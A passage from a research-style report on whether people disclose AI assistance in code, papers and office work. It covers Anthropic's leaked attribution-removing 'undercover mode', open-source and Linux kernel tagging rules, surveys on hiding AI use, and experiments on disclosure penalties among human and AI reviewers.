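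Anthropic confirmed the leak but seems not to have explained the mode. Its spokesperson told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*). Nolan (2026) quotes the same statement in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Scientific American asked the company for comment and received no response.

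The leaked code does not show how many public commits employees made with the mode on, whether they told maintainers about the AI in some other way, or whether any maintainer was misled. It also does not show how AI work is attributed inside Anthropic's own codebase. The mode did not turn on automatically in the internal repositories on the company's list. The case is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's safety researchers hide AI assistance from one another, but better evidence that a company can use a default setting to remove marks of AI authorship from its employees' public work without each employee deciding to conceal anything.

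### What open-source projects ask for

Whether an unmarked commit breaks a rule depends on the project. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) report on 281 AI policies from popular repositories and well-known organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Almost half (48.8%) require disclosure, 4.6% explicitly make it optional, and the rest give no guidance on it. These percentages exclude projects without a policy. The researchers searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found policies in only 245.

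Some of the projects they quote have rules that contradict each other:

| Project | Rule on marking AI assistance | A contribution that does not mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deno | Disclose it in the pull request description | Breaks the rule, and maintainers reject it if they suspect undisclosed AI |
| RustPython | Name the tool and the extent of its use, with an "Assisted-by" trailer and not "Co-authored-by" | Breaks the rule |
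| Python | Disclosure is welcome but optional | Is acceptable |
| Requests | Remove AI co-author tags and take ownership of every line | Follows the rule on tags |

An Anthropic employee who left undercover mode's output unedited would have broken the rules of Deno and RustPython but followed Requests' rule on tags. In a project that bans AI code, the employee would have broken the rule by using Claude at all, and the missing trailer would have made the violation harder to notice.

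Projects also write rules for AI agents, in files that the agents read before starting work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found such files in about a quarter of 22,854 popular repositories. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit AI attribution and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it. A Claude model assigned these categories, and a person checked only a small sample, so the percentages are approximate. The pattern is still plausible, because many maintainers seem to want to know about AI use when they review a change but do not want a product's name in the permanent history.

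Maintainers who ask for disclosure mostly want help deciding how closely to read a change. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) calls this "review calibration" and cites the Spec Kit project, which tells contributors that undisclosed AI use makes it harder to judge how much scrutiny a change needs. A few projects ask for enough detail to make such calibration practical. Picoclaw, quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), asks contributors to place every pull request in one of three categories: fully AI-generated and then checked by the contributor, mostly AI-generated with significant human changes, or mostly human-written.

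### The Linux kernel's argument over a tag

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, argued about these questions in public in 2026. They already required every contributor to add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding this line because only a person can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

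The certificate does not show whether AI helped, so the kernel project added a second line, "Assisted-by", which originally named both the tool and the model version. The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the policy, promised to write the rule down but not to enforce it.

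Within months, developers wanted to change the tag. On 1 July Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Theodore Ts'o, in a message quoted by Chehab (2026), also supported leaving out the model, because some developers might be using unreleased products with secret names. Undercover mode addressed the same problem, but the shorter tag would solve it without hiding the use of AI.

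Layton wanted to drop the tag, arguing that not everyone used it and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied that he wanted to know about AI use so that he could review the code accordingly, and that the tag was already useful for many patches he handled. In a related exchange, one developer said that nobody could enforce the rule, since a contributor could always deny using AI, and that it penalised honest contributors. Another answered that maintainers would trust a contributor less after catching them hiding AI use.

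Kroah-Hartman's argument about the tags' purpose is stronger, because even an incomplete signal can help a maintainer decide what to review more closely. But Layton was right that nobody should treat the tags as a count of AI-assisted patches. When Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated Brauner's proposal, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches. The permanent history of those patches therefore left out AI use that the contributor had disclosed and the reviewer knew about.

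Hora and colleagues report that the Linux kernel project has since stopped requiring model names. By November 2026, the project's page on AI assistants no longer had a section on attribution, though this alone does not show whether the project had dropped the tag or moved the rule elsewhere. A separate kernel document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, tells contributors to be transparent about where their content came from.

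### How often developers declare AI-written code

Researchers can easily count declarations of AI use, but they rarely know how much code AI wrote, which they need to calculate a disclosure rate. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an unusually clear exception, a project in which AI models wrote a long computer-checked proof in the programming language Lean. Models produced all 2,778 of the repository's commits, but only 788 (28.4%) carried any sign of it. Of these, 464 came from accounts named after agents and 324 had a co-author trailer. Git attributed the remaining 1,990 commits to people.

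Nobody was trying to hide the AI's role, since the project was meant to have AI do the work. In the early months the agents ran on the researchers' own computers and committed under the researchers' names by default. The team set up separate accounts and trailers only later. The 28.4% comes from a single project and can't be used to estimate the rate elsewhere, but it does show how incomplete marking can be even when a team is completely open about using AI.

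Larger studies lack a known total of AI-written commits. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories that had each received at least one pull request from a coding agent. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of the commits carried the mark of one of five agents, and Claude Code accounted for 83% of those. The researchers left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules could not identify its commits, so some may be labelled human. They treat the 6% as a lower bound on AI activity.

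The rates are even lower in scientific software. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, counted attribution lines in 19 projects from January to September 2026. In the median quantum computing project, 0.57% of commits and 0.43% of pull requests included a declaration of AI use. The medians for the other scientific projects were 1.54% of commits and 4.56% of pull requests. All eight of the other projects had a pull request form with a question about AI, compared with three of the 11 quantum projects, which may explain part of the gap.

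In a survey by the same team, 78% of respondents (715 of 917) said they used AI for quantum tasks. The gap between 78% and less than 1% is hard to explain without a lot of unmarked assistance, even though the respondents were not the same people as the contributors to those projects, and someone can use AI daily without submitting any of its code. A few people sometimes accounted for most of the disclosures. In one project, a single contributor made 97% of the commits declared as AI-assisted, so a project's disclosure rate may reflect one person's settings.

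Two earlier studies searched for mentions of AI tools by name. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) started from more than 200,000 repositories and found 1,292 cases, across 156 repositories, in which developers said they had used AI. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 commits and found that 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool with writing code. That share rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025.

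Kraishan found the commits by searching for words such as "copilot" and "claude", so the 29.5% does not measure how much AI-written code developers disclose. The search missed code whose author never mentioned AI, and it picked up commits that merely discussed a tool. The largest group, 64.8%, contained messages such as "Adding Copilot support", which may describe ordinary human work. Kraishan also reports requiring repositories to have at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, but 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer.

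Kraishan found that commits mentioning Claude gave explicit credit 80.5% of the time, against 9.0% for Copilot. He interprets attribution as a strategy developers use to manage their reputation. Default settings are a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Claude Code adds its trailer unless the user turns it off, while someone who accepts Copilot's suggestions in an editor has often had to write any credit by hand. If so, these rates reflect software companies' choice of defaults at least as much as programmers' candor.

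### What a label can tell a reviewer

Code can lack an AI label for many reasons. The author may have written every line without AI, turned attribution off, pasted code from a chat window, followed a project's rule against AI tags, or sent a labelled patch to a maintainer who removed the label. Horikawa and colleagues describe an unlabelled pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only completed lines as he typed. The public record does not show which of them was right.

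Software that tries to detect AI-written code is an unreliable substitute for missing marks. Horikawa and colleagues removed the marks from agents' commits and trained detectors to distinguish them from human commits. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector ranked the agent's as more suspicious about 86% of the time. But agent commits were so rare that at most a third of the commits it flagged had carried an agent's mark. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unmarked AI code, so the true proportion could be higher. The detectors also relied mainly on long messages and large changes, which a person can easily alter. They worked less well on tools they had not seen in training, and one detector did little better than chance on Claude Code.

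Even when AI authorship is labelled, the label may not show whether a person checked the code. Claude Code adds the same co-author line whether or not the programmer has read the change. During the kernel debate, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a tag that lists the tasks AI performed, such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This is more useful because a reviewer who sees that AI wrote both the code and its tests knows not to rely on the tests, but it still doesn't show whether a person checked either.

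The record of a code review can also hide AI authorship. In the Lean project, AI reviewers opened all 6,426 comment threads attached to particular lines of code. AI agents posted 782 of the 790 replies through the researchers' accounts, so humans appeared to be answering an automated reviewer. The researchers themselves mostly gave high-level direction elsewhere.

An AI developer could avoid some of these problems more easily than an open-source project can, because it controls its employees' tools. It could enforce attribution settings centrally, give every agent its own account, and compare commits with session logs. But a safety researcher may run a short scoring script once and never commit it, and Git then records neither an author nor a review.

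## What workers and researchers say about hiding AI use

A commit with no AI mark does not show whether anyone left the mark out on purpose. One way to find out is to ask people, and universities, software companies and job-advice websites have done so since 2025. Most of the people they asked do ordinary office work, and several of the studies' sponsors sell products to employers who might worry about the answers.

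### The largest survey

The largest of these surveys, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. According to the report, 57% of employees who use AI at work have done so in "non-transparent ways", which include avoiding disclosure and presenting AI output as their own.

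Employees said how often they had done each of these things at work:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided revealing that they used AI | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% |

When asked how often they avoid revealing AI use, 61% of respondents gave an answer other than "never", as did 55% when asked about presenting its output as their own. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports the same figures.

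The 57% is harder to interpret, but it is probably some kind of average. It can't be the share of employees who did at least one of the two things, which must be at least 61%, or the share who did both, which is at most 55%.

The 42% of employees who sometimes or often avoid mentioning AI are a better guide to how common concealment is than the 61%, which includes people who did so only once. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers think people may still have under-reported behaviour that makes them look bad.

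### Surveys by software companies

Ivanti, which sells IT and security software, surveyed more than 6,000 office workers and reported the results in *Nearly a Third of Employees are Keeping Their AI-Driven Productivity a Secret* (2025). Of these workers, 42% used generative AI at work, and 32% of those users said they were keeping it secret from their employer, which is about 13% of everyone surveyed.

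WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells software that helps employees use other software, including AI. In July 2025 it surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI in their jobs and reported that 49% had "claimed not to use AI to avoid judgment" (WalkMe, 2025). Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*, put the figure at 48.8% overall and 53.4% among top executives.

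The difference between executives and everyone else may be due to chance. WalkMe reported a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points for the whole sample. The margin for executives alone must be wider, and would be about ten points if the survey included 100 of them.

It is also unclear what the 48.8% admitted to. WalkMe's 2025 announcement describes them as claiming not to use AI, and Lichtenberg describes them as hiding it. WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) gave 48.7% as the 2025 share who had passed off AI-generated work as their own. The figures are so close that all three descriptions probably refer to one question. But passing off AI-generated work could include putting your name on a memo that AI drafted, which doesn't require lying about whether you use AI.

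By June 2026, the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own had fallen to 32.5%, in a new sample of 2,037 US workers. WalkMe says workers have become more comfortable with AI. That could mean they now mention using it more often, which would help a reviewer, or that they now see AI drafts as entirely their own work, which would not.

### Surveys of researchers

About a third of researchers in a 2026 survey had never disclosed AI use when publishing, according to Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, who are developing a global standard for disclosing AI use in research. They appear to mean a survey of just over 1,000 researchers that the publisher Springer Nature and TBI Communications ran in 2025. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reported the results the following April and announced a new Springer Nature journal for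 AI-assisted research.

Many of these researchers may not have been hiding anything, since the most common uses in the survey were translation and summarising. Disclosure also varied by field. In medicine, 70% of respondents said they always disclosed AI use and 9% said they never did, while in science, technology, engineering and mathematics 34% said they always did.

In 2025 the journal *Nature* polled 5,000 researchers. Relatively few had used AI to prepare manuscripts, but those who had often said they did not disclose it (Library Learning Space, 2025).

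Researchers may also overstate how often they disclose. In the Springer Nature survey, 39% said they always did, but only 0.1% of papers in a large sample declared the use of AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026).

### A misreported figure about layoffs

If fear for their jobs makes people hide AI use, concealment should be more common at companies that have laid people off, and it seems to be. In *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, written for the HR company Deel, Caldwell (2026) says that 62.8% of workers who used AI to take over a coworker's tasks never told their manager, and that "concealment climbed to 74.3%" at companies with layoffs.

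In an April 2026 survey by ResumeBuilder (2026), a website that helps people write résumés, 74.3% of workers at companies with many layoffs had used AI to take over a coworker's tasks. ResumeBuilder did not publish a separate concealment rate for those companies.

The 62.8% figure does measure concealment, but only among the 607 respondents who had taken over a coworker's tasks. The survey also included only people who were at least "probably concerned" about layoffs at their company, so the figure is weak evidence about workers in general. ResumeBuilder describes the 62.8% in one place as not disclosing AI's role and in another as not telling the manager how much of the work AI was doing. Some of them may have mentioned AI without saying how much of the work it did, as 38.7% of the group said they had done.

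### How wording moves the total

Novorésumé, another résumé website, made the clearest distinction between not mentioning AI use and actively hiding it. In *The AI Workplace Audit*, 46.9% of AI users said their manager knew everything about their AI use, and 30.5% said their manager knew about it but not how much. Another 21.6% said their manager had no idea how much they used it, and just 1% said they were actively hiding it. Novorésumé combined the last two groups and reported in a heading that nearly one in four workers is hiding AI use.

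Most of that group may never have mentioned their AI use. Of the AI users, 17.4% said their manager had never asked, while 7.6% said they had been asked and had lied. More people admitted to lying than to actively hiding AI use, perhaps because some who once lied have since told the truth.

Two other surveys used almost the same question but got very different results. The résumé website Resume Now found that 15% of employed US adults had used AI privately without telling their manager, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). The marketing agency OutreachX found that 45% of workers had used AI without telling a manager, according to BetaNews' *Shadow AI?*. Wording can't explain most of that gap, so the two companies probably surveyed very different groups.

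The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a survey of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models. The headline figure, 46%, is the share who said they would hide their AI use. Some of them may never have had the chance, so the figure doesn't show how many people have done so.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | What they said | Share |
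|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResumeBuilder | Résumé tools | Workers worried about layoffs who took over a coworker's tasks with AI | Did not tell their manager how much AI did | 62.8% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | Software for adopting AI | US workers who use AI | Claimed not to use AI, to avoid judgment | 49% |
| The Next Web, on Use.AI | Access to AI models | Adults in several regions | Would hide AI use | 46% |
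| BetaNews, on OutreachX | Marketing | US workers | Have used AI without telling a manager | 45% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Consulting (KPMG) | Employees who use AI | Avoid revealing AI use at least sometimes | 42% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | Software for adopting AI | US workers who use AI | Have passed off AI work as their own | 32.5% |
| Ivanti | IT and security software | Office workers who use generative AI | Keep it secret from their employer | 32% |
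| Trade and Industry Development, on Resume Now | Résumé tools | Employed US adults | Have used AI privately without telling their manager | 15% |
| Novorésumé | Résumé tools | Workers who use AI | Are actively hiding it from their manager | 1% |

Several of these sponsors benefit from a high figure. Ivanti, for example, sells security software, and its announcement warns that unauthorised AI tools create cybersecurity risks. But a commercial interest does not make a result wrong, and WalkMe published a large fall in its own headline measure.

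Surveys can also produce figures that are too low, because respondents have to admit to something embarrassing. *Underreporting of AI use* notes that surveys of how many people use AI at all can differ by up to 40 percentage points in the same setting. The researchers asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. According to KQED, the students put their peers' use about 30 points higher than their own. They may have been hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both.

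### Which reasons have the most support

Credit has stronger support than job security or vague rules in these surveys.

In Ivanti's survey, 36% of people who kept their AI use secret liked having a "secret advantage", 30% worried that their job might be cut, and 27% did not want people to question their ability. EMARKETER's *AI at work* adds that 24% mentioned the public's negative view of AI. The percentages add up to more than 100%, so some people gave more than one reason.

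Worries about ability and about AI's reputation are both worries about credit. Wanting a secret advantage is mostly about credit too, since an employee who finishes early gets less of it if everyone knows how. But looking better than your colleagues also helps you keep your job, so some of the 36% may be motivated by job security.

Interviews published by Anthropic (2025) support the same conclusion. Claude interviewed 1,250 people recruited through crowdwork platforms. Of the 1,000 from the general workforce, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and told nobody about their own process. Among 125 creative professionals, 70% mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought. However, people who mentioned stigma did not necessarily hide their AI use, and an AI tool counted the mentions.

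WalkMe's 49% doesn't clearly support credit as the motive, because the question asked whether people had denied using AI "to avoid judgment". Someone who had denied it because they feared being replaced could not give that reason by agreeing.

Job security matters to a large minority. BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* reports that in a survey of 500 people for the software product Slingshot, 24% of employees cited job security as a reason for hiding AI use, while 47% of employers assumed it was one. ResumeBuilder's figure was much higher, but its respondents already feared layoffs. Of those who had taken over a coworker's tasks, 61.6% would worry about their own job if their manager fully understood how much AI was doing. BetaNews reports 30% for job fears and 27% for "impostor feelings" in the OutreachX data. Both figures match Ivanti's exactly,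 so they may come from the same data.

There is plenty of evidence that rules on AI use are vague, but little evidence that vague rules make people hide it. In the Melbourne study, 41% of the employees who use AI said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and 19% did not know if it had one. Fifty-six percent had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. WalkMe found in 2025 that 51% of workers had received conflicting guidance. *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025) mentions unclear policies alongside Ivanti's other reasons for hiding AI use, but gives no percentage.

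This may understate the effect of vague rules. People who don't know they should mention AI are unlikely to tell a survey they are hiding it. Vague rules probably explain much of the silence in Novorésumé's 21.6%, but less of the deliberate concealment Ivanti asked about. The high disclosure rate in medicine also suggests that a field's expectations matter, though medical researchers may differ from others in many other ways.

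Rules alone don't guarantee good behaviour either. In the Melbourne study, 67% of employees whose organisation banned generative AI uploaded sensitive information or otherwise misused AI, compared with 56% of those whose organisation had a policy on it and 33% of those without a policy. Part of the difference arises because employees without a policy can't break one.

### Whether this applies inside AI developers

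None of these surveys asked staff at an AI developer whether they hide AI assistance from colleagues, managers or assessors. A company may have asked its own staff and kept the answers private. The earlier surveys that METR (2026) lists, including several from Anthropic, measured how much AI improved productivity.

The general results probably don't apply well to a company where AI writes most of the code. Admitting to AI use there carries little stigma, and staff may be tempted to exaggerate it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the researcher Alex Imas agreed that people may over-report AI use where employers want them to use it. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 33% of workers said they had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were, about as many as said they had passed off its work as their own.

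METR's survey is the closest evidence on technical staff. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 people, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, and median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they know that developers can overestimate such gains.

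METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

METR's survey shows inflated estimates of AI's benefits, not false claims of having used it. A researcher can mistakenly believe that AI tripled their speed and still report accurately which scripts it wrote. Overstating AI use would mostly waste reviewers' time, unless people labelled so much work as AI-assisted that the label no longer helped anyone decide what to read.

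Staff at AI developers could still be tempted to hide how little of their own judgment went into their work, because when everyone uses AI, people earn credit for their judgment. Minh Pham, a finance manager at Microsoft, told Caldwell that his problem was working out how much of an improvement came from the employee and how much from the tool. His team encourages AI use, and he did not see people hiding it as the problem. Some of his staff had trusted AI's numbers without understanding them, so he began asking people to explain their reasoning.

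Anthropic's interviews suggest that people may underestimate AI's share of the work even when they talk about it openly. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with a task and 35% as doing it for them. Anthropic's analysis of actual Claude conversations found a much more even split, with Claude helping in 47% of tasks and doing the task for the user in 49%. The gap is only suggestive, because the interviews and conversations came from different people and users may have edited Claude's answers afterward.

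The 125 scientists Anthropic interviewed are probably a better comparison for safety researchers than office workers are. They generally did not fear losing their jobs to AI, so they had less of that motive to hide their AI use. They mostly used AI for tasks such as writing manuscripts and debugging analysis code, because they did not trust it with the core of their research. Anthropic's staff likewise used Opus 4.6 for debugging.

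METR wants AI companies to run better surveys of their staff's productivity. Those surveys could include questions about disclosure, though the questions would need careful wording. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, asked staff whether they knew the AI policy. One possible answer was "Yes, and follows it", but there was no separate option for staff who knew the policy and ignored it.

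## Experiments on how AI-assisted work is judged

Many workers in these surveys kept quiet about using AI because they expected others to think less of them. Researchers can test this expectation by showing judges the same work, or the same description of a person, and telling only some judges that AI helped. If they assign the judges at random, a consistent gap between the groups' ratings must come from what the judges were told. The disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings after someone admits using AI.

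Several studies measure this penalty with Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). If d is 0.5, a random rating from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if d is zero.

### Judging strangers who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. The AI group expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

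The second experiment showed that these fears had some basis. The researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, so they were not simply penalizing people for needing help. The researchers varied the employee's age, job and gender across 384 descriptions, and none of these made a difference (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

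In the third experiment, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never used it, knowing that their own pay depended on the chosen candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the candidate who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

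*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) measured trust instead of competence. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in all of them people placed less trust in someone who disclosed AI use. The Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

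Trust still fell when the researchers tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. This is discouraging for anyone designing rules that ask authors to say whether a person checked the work.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse company and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and they trusted him less than the other half did (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87.

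The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised AI use much more for social tasks than for technical ones such as writing code. The penalty for using AI to write a scoring script is therefore probably smaller than the penalty for using it to write a dismissal letter.

An experiment by the software company Atlassian suggests that in spring 2026 office workers still penalized colleagues for using AI. Atlassian asked 961 US workers to rate a colleague based on the same email. Those who read that AI had helped with it were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project.

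### Software engineers rating identical code

Two experiments come closer to a safety researcher's work, because engineers judged code that they could read. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers the same Python code and told them that another engineer had written it either with or without AI. Those who believed AI had helped rated the code's author as 9% less competent. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. CAMO, the University of Hong Kong research centre that published the working paper, reports that 1,026 engineers took part.

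In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report an overall penalty of d = 0.31 at a large Chinese technology firm where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. It came almost entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI. The penalty was 0.46 among them and 0.02 among those who had.

Butler and colleagues then ran a similar experiment at Microsoft, where nearly everyone had. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The commit message stated either that AI had assisted with the code or that the author had used no AI. The researchers also varied the author's job title between Level 1 Engineer (a junior grade) and Principal Engineer.

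The sentence about AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, on hiring recommendations, or on how many comments reviewers left. The effect on ratings of the author's competence was d = 0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company, but not one about half that size.

The engineers did rate identical code lower when its author was labeled junior, so the method could detect bias from a label. The comparison is imperfect because the author's job title appeared next to a name and photo at the top of the screen, while the AI disclosure was a sentence in the commit message, where some reviewers may have missed it. At least some noticed it, since 28 of 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the message disclosed it, compared with 7 of 236 when it did not.

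The two experiments are more consistent than they first appear. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. If those users had applied a penalty of 0.02 and everyone else 0.46, as the Chinese engineers did, the overall penalty would have been about 0.03, too small for either study to detect. This is only a rough check, because the two studies may have defined an AI user differently.

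The Microsoft result is the best available guide to how colleagues would judge AI-assisted work at an AI developer, where staff use AI at least as much as Microsoft's engineers do. It suggests that a researcher who tells colleagues that AI helped write a script will lose little or no standing. Microsoft's engineers seemed to expect this, rating their comfort with others knowing that they used AI to write code at 6.17 on a seven-point scale.

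### Essays, abstracts and papers

Li, Liang, Peng and Yin (2024) tested how disclosing AI assistance affects judgements of writing. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Guanlin Li, 2026) reports that disclosure lowered the average quality rating and made readers disagree more. Both effects were strongest when AI had generated content and weaker when it had only made small edits. When readers disagree more, an author's rating depends more on who reads the work.

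Guanlin Li applies this result to the peer review of scientific manuscripts, but the experiment tested general writing, such as essays. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) say they know of no study that has tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper.

The closest evidence they cite is more favourable to AI. In one study, machine-learning experts rated three versions of an abstract: one written by people, one generated by a language model and one edited by a language model. Experts who knew which version was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. In another study, decisions to accept scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had generated the text. However, an abstract is a short summary, and reviewers may be less accepting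 of AI's role in an analysis.

### When the penalty shrinks

Most of the evidence suggests that people who use AI are more forgiving of others who use it. Reif and colleagues found this among hiring managers, as did Acar and colleagues among engineers. Workplace norms may matter as well. In Atlassian's experiment, AI users were rated as much lazier overall, but the difference nearly disappeared among workers who said their team celebrated AI.

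Schilke and Reimann disagree that experience with AI removes the penalty. In *I Use AI at Work*, written for the Mexican business school EGADE, they report that people who viewed technology favourably or thought AI was accurate applied a smaller penalty, but people who were familiar with AI or used it frequently did not. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* also fits poorly with the idea that experience helps. Its 1,030 participants rated family doctors as less warm and less competent if the doctors' advertisements said they used AI, and the effect was stronger among younger people, who generally use AI more.

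The studies may conflict because they measured different kinds of experience. The engineers who had adopted AI used it for the same job they were judging, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day has learned little about whether a doctor should rely on it, and may have seen enough mistakes to worry. If so, a safety researcher who uses AI for code might still distrust a colleague who uses it to decide whether a model is deceptive.

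The penalty for using AI also depends on the task. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people assessed candidates for manual work, such as handwriting notes, or digital work, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital work, the penalty disappeared, and participants considered AI users slightly better suited to the job.

It is less clear how much detail a disclosure should include. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers saw news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds of the readers said they preferred detailed disclosures, but the researchers found a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the article, although not every disclosure lowered trust.

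In their 2026 article, Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine. They argue that people first notice that using AI is unusual, and only then doubt the person's commitment and sincerity. If AI no longer seems unusual, those doubts may never arise. Their experiment fits this account but does not prove that the impressions form in this order, because they measured all three after the disclosure and did not vary them separately. The Microsoft result would be expected if their account is right.

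### Admitting AI use or getting caught

People who hide their use of AI run the risk that someone else will reveal it. In tests by Schilke and Reimann, trust fell further when a third party exposed a person's AI use than when the person admitted it. They conclude in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that it may be better to be open about using AI.

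This conclusion depends on the chance of getting caught. The experiments compared two ways people can learn about AI use, but a researcher who doesn't mention it may never be found out, and would then avoid both penalties.

Exposure also gives people two reasons for distrust, the AI use and the attempt to hide it. At a company where everyone uses AI, colleagues could still mind the concealment even though they may not mind the AI use. Exposure could therefore reduce trust even where admitting AI use does not, which would give staff a good reason to be open. Butler and colleagues did not test exposure at Microsoft, so this remains a guess.

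### How AI reviewers respond

AI systems now review some work, including code and a draft risk report at Anthropic, before or alongside people. Leysen and colleagues tested whether such reviewers also apply a disclosure penalty. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to describe their use of AI, and changed only that description. Six AI models rated the papers on a scale from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

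The mildest statements reported AI help with grammar, code or research methods. None of these significantly changed any model's ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. A stronger statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. The most extreme said that AI had done everything.

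The table shows the average change in rating, compared with the same papers under the "no AI" statement, when the models gave a rating without first writing a review.

| AI reviewer | Help with writing | Agent ran the experiments | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
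| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

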